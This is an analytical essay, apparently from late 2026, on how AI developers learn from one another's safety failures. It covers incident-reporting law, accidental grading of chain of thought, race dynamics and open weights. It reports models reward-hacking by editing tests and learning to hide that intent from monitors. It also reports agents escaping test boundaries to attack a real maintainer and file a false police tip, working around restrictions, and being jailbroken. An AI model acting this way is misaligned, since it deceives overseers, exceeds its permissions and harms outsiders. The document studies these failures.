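*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that the body, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They haven't said what it could do to a member that breaks the rules.

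The three companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. But FINRA works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. The companies originally wanted federal oversight too. They went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Critics such as Bill Gates consider self-regulation insufficient.

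The plans for incident reports look more promising than the plans for tests as a way for companies to learn from each other. If developers described their failures in the same way, they could more easily tell whether they shared a rival's problem. Common tests would make results comparable, but if every company used only those tests, they would all miss the same faults. The body could reduce this risk by setting a minimum and encouraging members to add different tests of their own.

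The companies have also made promises to the US government. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety practices on 29 September. In December, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An auditor who works for several companies could notice a problem they share, but can tell them about it only if the contracts allow it.

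### What competition law allows

Competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices or agreeing to hold back their products, and authorities can object when competitors exchange sensitive business information. Telling a rival that a certain grader causes deception seems safe enough. Agreeing that neither company will release a model until both have fixed the grader is riskier, because customers would have to wait for both products.

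Companies and politicians disagree about whether the law is an obstacle. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need an exemption to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He pointed out that airlines help each other with safety. But two senators, the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Adam Schiff, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. In September, their proposal was reportedly part of the annual defence bill, but AI legislation had little chance of passing before the end of the year.

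Even if OpenAI is right about the law, an exemption could help by reassuring cautious lawyers. But it would probably leave out many ordinary alignment failures, such as flattery, that don't involve a loss of control. A company could also conclude that it shouldn't share anything the exemption doesn't list, so a broader exemption for safety findings might work better.

### What governments require companies to report

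Companies that share findings voluntarily can leave out the embarrassing ones. Several governments therefore require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes a general duty to report, and its voluntary code of practice adds deadlines.

| Law | What companies have to report | Deadline | Who receives it |
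|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined in much the same way | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
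| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health or property, and major cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | The European Commission's AI Office |

The deadlines are short enough for the next learning cycle, but they apply to reports made to the government. California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. A rival might wait about a year to learn that an incident had happened, and the summary may not explain what caused it. New York's office will also publish yearly reports. In the EU, the reports are confidential, and nothing requires companies to share the lessons with each other.

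The laws also don't cover most of the failures that developers could learn from. None of them would cover an assistant that deletes spreadsheet rows unless it caused serious harm. California's law counts a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The blackmail that Anthropic found in both companies' models came from such a test, so it wouldn't count.

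GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned about this and similar incidents only because companies, victims or government testers chose to disclose them.

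GovAI recommends that companies also report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing or internal use. It calls for independent investigations of serious cases, rules about which records developers must keep, and checks that companies have made the promised fixes and that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. These checks are probably the most important part for rivals. Independent investigators did much the same for American railways.

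Requiring more reports might make companies look less hard for problems, or write less down, if every discovery could lead to a penalty. GovAI therefore suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early and honestly. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of near misses and removes the names, and pilots who report an honest mistake can often avoid a penalty.

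At an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, also modelled on aviation. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong wants to include near misses and failures that businesses and governments notice when they use AI, because most knowledge about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers.

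Reports from users could show that several companies' models fail in the same way, which no single developer can see from its own records. But users can't see the training that caused a failure, so a developer would still have to explain the cause. Sharing may also help less than it does in aviation, where many airlines fly the same types of aircraft and can make the same repair. AI developers would often have to find a different fix for each model. The pilot would pass information between governments, so rivals would benefit only if those governments passed it on to them.

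In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and publicly disclosing cases of misalignment. AsiaOne reports that it began with six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Rivals can use these disclosures to check their own models for the same problems, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and how much to reveal about their causes.

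## Two mistakes repeated at several organisations

OpenAI's published cases of misalignment help its rivals only if the rivals act on them. One way to check whether companies do this is to look for mistakes they made after someone else had publicly warned against those mistakes. A company can't learn from a warning before it is published, so if we don't know when a company made a mistake, we can't draw any conclusion about copying or learning.

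Two mistakes have recurred at several organisations. Companies accidentally let graders read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, and AI agents taking a test acted on real computer systems outside the test.

### Why graders shouldn't read the reasoning

The warning about graders came from OpenAI in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues first showed that reading the chain of thought helps catch reward hacking. While OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model on coding tasks, the model found two ways to avoid the tests its programs had to pass. A monitor built on the weaker GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought, but 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final output.

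An obvious next step is to make the monitor part of the grader, so that training penalises the model for planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model, using tasks where it could easily cheat by editing the tests, which its instructions forbade. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, the researchers undid those edits and reran the original tests.

The model trained against the monitor cheated less than one trained without it, and wrote honest solutions more often. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. The model would consider sensible ways to repair the program in its chain of thought, then rewrite a test so that it passed. A developer relying only on the monitor would have thought the problem was solved.

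Early in training the penalty only helped, but later it did harm. On realistic tasks, a developer usually has no independent measure that shows when to stop applying it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest putting no training pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is slightly worse or costs more to run.

That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave similar advice in a joint position paper, so from then on at least some people at all three companies knew about the danger. The paper also asked developers to report when their models reason less in visible text. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that researchers say OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text, and points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the joint paper.

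### Anthropic's three exposures

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three occasions on which Anthropic exposed a model's reasoning in training. The first affected Claude Opus 4, and seems to have happened because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid the practice. The second was a technical error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes (single attempts at a training task), but most of those episodes came near the end of training, when they may have more influence on the finished model.

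The third was much larger. Anthropic disclosed in an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that an error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

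Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down. In one reassuring test, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when researchers replaced its written reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't hiding a private code in its choice of words. But a model could pass that test and still leave out its intention to cheat, as happened in OpenAI's experiment.

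Anthropic did check its training tasks. Before training, it looked for ways to cheat, instructions that didn't match the rewards, and incentives to seek power. During training, it monitored the model's attempts with a system that had reliably caught about 90% of the realistic cheats in a trial. These checks concern what a task rewards and how the model behaves, so they could easily miss a grader that reads more than it should.

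Redwood Research thinks the 8% error would have been easy to find. Someone who knew what to look for and read the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes would have had only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing it (0.92^100). The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier, much rarer error. A company could look for that error by changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt and checking whether the score changes. A program can do this for a huge number of attempts.

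Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the 4.6 models would have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It guesses that many groups at Anthropic built training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure all of them hid the reasoning. It also notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on reading chains of thought when it argued that its models were safe, so the company may have been more careful about the things it did rely on.

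### OpenAI's scan of its own training

The same article praises OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. The evidence was that staff were reportedly working hard to protect the chain of thought, and that the models often wrote openly that they intended to misbehave.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. It had built a system that automatically detects when a grader can read the chain of thought, run it over past training, and found several affected models. The mistake affected under 3.8% of samples in the worst cases, and 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had broken its own rule about a year after publishing the experiment that the rule was based on, and well-informed outsiders hadn't noticed.

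OpenAI argued that the damage was probably small. It showed Redwood Research an early draft of its analysis and changed it in response to criticism. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis, but says the evidence removed only 80% of the extra concern that news of the error had caused.

OpenAI's first piece of evidence was that the affected graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could read the reasoning. Any difference was no bigger than the difference between two graders that couldn't read it and had slightly different instructions. The second was that a general measure of how well the chain of thought can be monitored stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on this measure, but it didn't rerun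 the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Together, these results make a large effect unlikely. A small effect could still matter, and Redwood Research gives an example. Suppose a model mentions that it wants power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those cases. With 1.5% of all attempts affected, this would happen in 15 attempts per million. (Redwood Research's figure is ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect this, but over a long training run the model might learn to stop mentioning that it wants power, while still wanting it.

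Whether the run was long enough is hard for an outsider to judge, because OpenAI treats the amount of reinforcement learning as a commercial secret. Redwood Research guesses that it could have been ten trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule out that the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected attempts. In that case, the faulty incentive could have applied to

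*1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens*

That is plausibly more training than in almost any study of how quickly reinforcement learning makes reasoning unreliable. The 1.5% share of attempts affected is therefore not very reassuring without the total number of attempts.

OpenAI partly addressed this by running several experiments in which graders could read the reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model. Properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded didn't change substantially. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but rare admissions of bad intentions might respond differently to training. Redwood puts the chance that the models learned to hide such intentions at perhaps 3%, and would like OpenAI to test this directly.

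The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. The case looks very reasonable if the missing information is favourable, but Redwood Research calls it "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects that OpenAI reports selectively. The review made the disclosure more useful to everyone else, because OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

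A model's reasoning may be hard to monitor even if the company hides it from every grader. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor. Training on final answers can also change how a model writes its reasoning. Redwood Research thinks either of these could easily matter more than accidentally grading a small share of the reasoning, so it warns against focusing too much on that mistake.

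### What Google measured

Google's disclosure in October 2026 is the most informative about the harm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. As training went on, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

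If those signs are a fair guide to the number of cheats, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the mentioned cheats would have concluded that cheating fell by 10%, when it rose by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, but two small runs aren't enough to tell how big the effect would be in a production model.

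The harm from accidentally grading chains of thought may also differ between companies. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model available in October, but nobody knew that at its release because the test didn't exist yet. A model with more control can presumably learn more quickly to hide its intentions, so an amount of accidental grading that did little harm at OpenAI might do more at Google.

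### Who could have learned from whom

The table puts the errors in order. OpenAI's warning came out in March 2025.

| Developer and model | When the error happened | When the developer disclosed it | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Before release in May 2025 | In a later risk report | Unknown |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 (first error) | Before release in February 2026 | February 2026 | Under 0.01% |
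| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Before their releases between February and April 2026 | April 2026 | About 8% for Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI, several models including GPT-5.4 Thinking | Before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026 | May 2026 | Under 3.8% at worst |
| Google, a small run | Unknown | October 2026 | Not comparable |

Opus 4 came out only about two months after OpenAI's paper, so much of its training may have been finished before the paper appeared. The date of Google's run is unknown, so we can't draw a conclusion from either case.

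The errors in the 4.6 models and GPT-5.4, by contrast, almost certainly happened after the warning and probably after the joint paper. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 when Anthropic disclosed the 8% error, so it didn't ignore Anthropic's example. The two companies made the same mistake at about the same time, without knowing about each other's.

Anthropic's second and third exposures are more worrying, because they suggest that a company may not learn even from its own mistakes. Anthropic found one leak in the training of Opus 4.6 but missed a much bigger one in the same model, and the bigger leak continued into Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have found the small leak too late to change much of Mythos Preview's training. Even so, the worked example counts a developer's own lessons at full value, which seems too generous here.

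### Agents that acted outside their tests

The second mistake is less fully documented. An early warning came in September 2024, when OpenAI's safety report on o1 described a hacking test in which the model got into a part of OpenAI's own testing system that it wasn't supposed to use. In 2026, agents being tested reached systems that belonged to other people.

One of them was Hugging Face. The break-in there by OpenAI's agents was public by September 2026, but that doesn't show whether other testers could have known about it during the summer.

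AISI ran its July hacking test with internet access and without the models' usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So the model didn't attack simply because it mistook a real person for part of the test.

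On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the incident and tell them. It called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

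Anthropic's July incident happened in the same month that AISI's test began, so it can't count as a failure to learn from AISI. In November, Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI also reported that agents had reached outside systems during tests. The reports' dates don't show when the tests took place, so we can't tell whether either organisation had ignored the earlier incidents.

Testers in different organisations seem to have shared the assumption that an agent with a task and an internet connection would mostly stay within the task. This kind of overlap lowers the effective number of developers.

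### Knowing a rule and enforcing it

OpenAI's researchers understood as well as anyone why graders shouldn't read the chain of thought, but some of the company's graders read it anyway. The rule is easy to agree with but harder to follow, because whoever builds a training task has to hide the reasoning from its grader every time, and someone has to notice when they don't. The researchers who write papers about the danger may never see most of those tasks.

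The principle had reached all three companies by July 2025 at the latest. The process for catching mistakes is harder to share, because a scan written for OpenAI's training software probably won't run on Anthropic's. But a company can describe how a check works, such as changing the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes, and a rival could then build its own version in a few weeks. A disclosure that explains how the company found its mistake is therefore more useful to rivals than one that only admits it.

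The same distinction between principles and processes applies to the escaped agents. Developers can give an agent the principle that it should stay within its test, but the models often worked around restrictions. Cutting off live internet access is a process, and it is much more dependable because it doesn't rely on the agent following instructions. However, some abilities are hard to test without the real internet.

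Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development to AI systems. Current models mostly optimize for whatever someone might check, so they could easily miss a leak that no test covers. A future model might deliberately leave one in place. AI systems could also run far more checks than people have time for, but only if someone first decides what to check.

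### Did disclosure lead others to look?

A more hopeful reading of this history is that when one company admits to a mistake, others search their own records and disclose what they find. A cluster of disclosures in a single year would then be a sign that companies are learning from each other. The mistakes may have been made earlier, and some might never have come to light without another company's disclosure.

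The timing fits this reading fairly well. OpenAI announced the results of its scan within about a month of Anthropic's disclosure. If Redwood Research is right that a basic check takes a couple of weeks to build, OpenAI had time to build and run one. Anthropic published its review of actions on real websites about two months after AISI had found a similar problem with one of Anthropic's models. Both searches led to changes, and OpenAI's scan may well keep OpenAI from repeating the error.

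But timing alone can't show that one disclosure caused the next. OpenAI may have started building its scan before Anthropic said anything. Staff at either company could also have found their problems through routine checks.

Even if the hopeful reading is right, the searches came late. OpenAI discovered that it had broken its own rule fourteen months after its paper, which would be too late to help anyone in the two-year example. By then, companies had released several affected models. If they train later models on those models' outputs, some of the damage may remain after the fix.

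Models whose training began after May 2026 will be a better test, because by then all three companies had good reason to check their graders. If the error turns up again in one of those models, the disclosures didn't work. If no company reports it, that will be only weak evidence that they did, because the 8% error went unnoticed through the release of two models. The evidence would be much stronger if each company let an outside reviewer examine a random sample of what its graders could read.

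## Whether more developers leave less time to learn

Anthropic and OpenAI might have caught their grading errors sooner if they had hurried less, and rivalry is one reason they hurry. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. An extra developer may therefore add chances to learn by trial and error but leave every developer less time for it.

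### Breadth against depth

If rivalry cuts the two years in the earlier example to eighteen months, each team's serial depth falls from four six-month cycles to three, however many teams there are.

Compare one developer working alone for two years with five developers working for eighteen months. The lone developer has 3 usable lessons. Each of the five has only 2 of its own, but its rivals have another 8, so at a transfer rate of 1/3 it has the equivalent of about 4.7 lessons. That assumes no delay and no overlap. With overlap, each of the five does better than the lone developer only if

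*transfer rate × (effective number of developers − 1) > 1/2*

At a transfer rate of 1/3, five developers do better than the lone developer only if their effective number is above 2.5, which requires a correlation below 0.25. Most correlations measured on ordinary questions are higher. At a correlation of 0.6, the five would do slightly worse than the lone developer even if every lesson transferred perfectly.

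In practice, the choice is more often between four developers and five. At a correlation of 0.2, adding a fifth raises each developer's total over two years from 4.5 lessons to about 4.8. If part of a cycle counts as part of a lesson, this gain disappears once the fifth developer brings the deadline forward by about a month.

These calculations treat all lessons as interchangeable. If alignment takes four cycles in sequence, adding developers cannot make up for losing one cycle. On the other hand, a newcomer may be too far behind to make the leaders hurry, or competition with another country may set the deadline anyway. Rivalry could also shorten the cycles. Four cycles fit into eighteen months if each takes four and a half months, but a team in a hurry may save that time by not checking whether its fixes work.

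### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams building AI affects the precautions they take. Each of *n* teams has an ability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise results in disaster.

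A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

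*s = µ / (e × n)*

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's level of safety, because a team that doesn't expect to win has little to lose by cutting corners.

The table uses the paper's formulas to give the chance of a disaster when enmity is 1 and ability ranges from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
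|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when teams know their own or each other's ability. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone's ability is public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so a close rival does much more harm than a distant one. Unfortunately, the close rival probably also has the most relevant lessons to offer.

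More teams don't always increase the risk. If teams know only their own ability, enmity is 0.5 and ability ranges from 0 to 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. But Armstrong and colleagues think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and suggest encouraging them to merge.

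The warning about knowledge concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not what they have learned about safety. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a report on how a model misbehaves often reveals what the model can do. But public rankings already show roughly who is ahead, so keeping safety findings secret would do little to stop teams from knowing where they stand.

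The model also leaves out learning, so it includes the drawback of extra teams but not the benefit. In the model, safety is purely a sacrifice, and no team can reduce that sacrifice by studying another's mistakes. In practice, precautions sometimes pay for themselves, because customers prefer safer products, such as a spreadsheet assistant that doesn't delete rows by mistake.

In another respect, the model may understate the risk from extra teams, because it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If each of five real developers had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10%. That chance would be somewhat lower if the developers were similar, because their disasters would tend to coincide.

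### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider the most extreme merger, which would leave a single Western project. They expect this to reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams within the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies instead.

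Merging the companies wouldn't necessarily leave more time either. Pooling their computing power could speed up the work, and China might respond by centralising its own. On the other hand, bureaucracy and weaker innovation would slow the project down. A longer American lead would make it safer to pause at the crucial moment, but a government that created the project to beat China might find pausing politically hard.

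The effect on safety effort is also mixed. Competing companies have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. A single project would lack these incentives. It could appoint a team to test its models as OpenAI tested Anthropic's, but that team would answer to the same managers as the models' developers. Forethought is particularly concerned that fewer independent experts would be able to notice if someone had made an AI secretly loyal to a small group.

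A single project would have fewer systems to protect and probably better security, but it would be a more tempting target. Its staff could presumably share failed experiments, graders and training data, so the transfer rate between its teams might be close to 1. Outsiders would probably learn less than they do now.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. They tentatively guess it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks the chance is much higher could reasonably put more weight on the time a merger might save.

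One of their compromises looks like a good way to learn. A central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, and several companies would fine-tune its models and sell access to them. The models would have similar structures but different later training, which was the most favourable case in the earlier calculation. But they would all inherit any fault in the shared base model.

### When sharing speeds up capabilities

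Safety findings can teach developers about alignment but also shorten the time left to learn. RLHF began partly as safety research, but it also gave companies a product to sell. Fixing reward hacking can likewise make a model both safer and more useful, because a model that stops cheating on its tasks is more likely to do them. A company can reduce this problem by publishing the failure and the test for it without the training method, though rivals then have to find their own fix.

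When a developer releases a model's weights, competitors can build on the model without paying for the pretraining, and can distil from it without anyone limiting their use. Keeping the weights closed only partly prevents this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling its open-weight GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios.

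Anthropic's strategy depends on other companies adopting published safety methods and copying responsible practices, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

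Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore induces its rivals to race towards both better safety and superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are, in his view, woefully inadequate. Amodei's evidence concerns hiring, so it may be a poor guide to whether rivals adopt a difficult technical fix.

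### Weights that nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o for everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model can only put a fix in the next version. People who have downloaded the old one can keep using it, even after the developer has learned from the mistake.

Other safeguards fail for a similar reason. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that monitoring, filters and bans require control over access to the model. Refusal training doesn't require that control, but anyone who has the weights can edit them to remove the refusals, as Arditi and colleagues did.

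The safeguards of the leading open-weight models are also weak in practice. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reports that this newer model helped with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but that a simple bypass raised the figure to as much as 99.4%. Another non-profit, FAR.AI, found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still patch them.

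Supporters of open weights reply that people defending against attacks can use them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

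How dangerous the models are also matters, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the same test as a sign that the alarm may be greater than the threat. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, but the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off.

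But that reassurance lasted only until August. Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that hacks about as well as today's best closed models.

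Open weights also help independent safety researchers, as some people who worry about them acknowledge. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open weights speed up safety research, including his own group's, and spread power more widely, but that nobody can stop bad actors from misusing them.

Withholding only the most dangerous weights may keep most of the research benefit at much less risk. Few published safety results have needed a frontier model, so most outside researchers would lose fairly little.

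### Calls to slow down

By mid-2026, many people inside the companies wanted more time. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why slowing down is hard. All the companies might be better off if they all slowed down, but none thinks it can safely do so alone.

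In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown without waiting for such tools. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the failures that matter now. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work with today's models could greatly reduce the risk. At six months per cycle, that extra time would add two to four cycles to every developer's serial depth, even if rivals shared nothing.

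His plan could also help lessons spread. The first step is to let outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's, and assess training processes as well as finished models. They might then see the graders that outsiders currently can't. The next steps are agreements on standards and speed, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Embedded evaluators would make these agreements easier to trust because they could check whether a rival was slowing down.

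Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya saw the call as a case for stopping open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

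In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) proposes a different way to slow the race: requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. That would presumably make being first less profitable, and outside researchers would no longer have to wait for an open model to catch up. But companies couldn't recall a flawed model once its weights were published. The rule also wouldn't cover internal models, so companies might keep their best ones to themselves.

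Bengio (2026) doubts that frontier AI companies will slow down enough. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged their safety-minded staff to quit. He rejects the argument that each company, or the United States, must win the race because others would be worse, and says safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

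That concession matters for learning by trial and error. Bengio wants employees to quit, including those best placed to find out why a frontier model misbehaves, and their former employers might keep training models at the same pace without them. He also wants them to join efforts such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed over $200 million to its work. A group with a different approach is less likely to repeat the big companies' mistakes, so it could add more to the effective number of developers than another company that takes the usual approach. But the big companies may find its lessons harder to use unless they are willing to change how they build their models.
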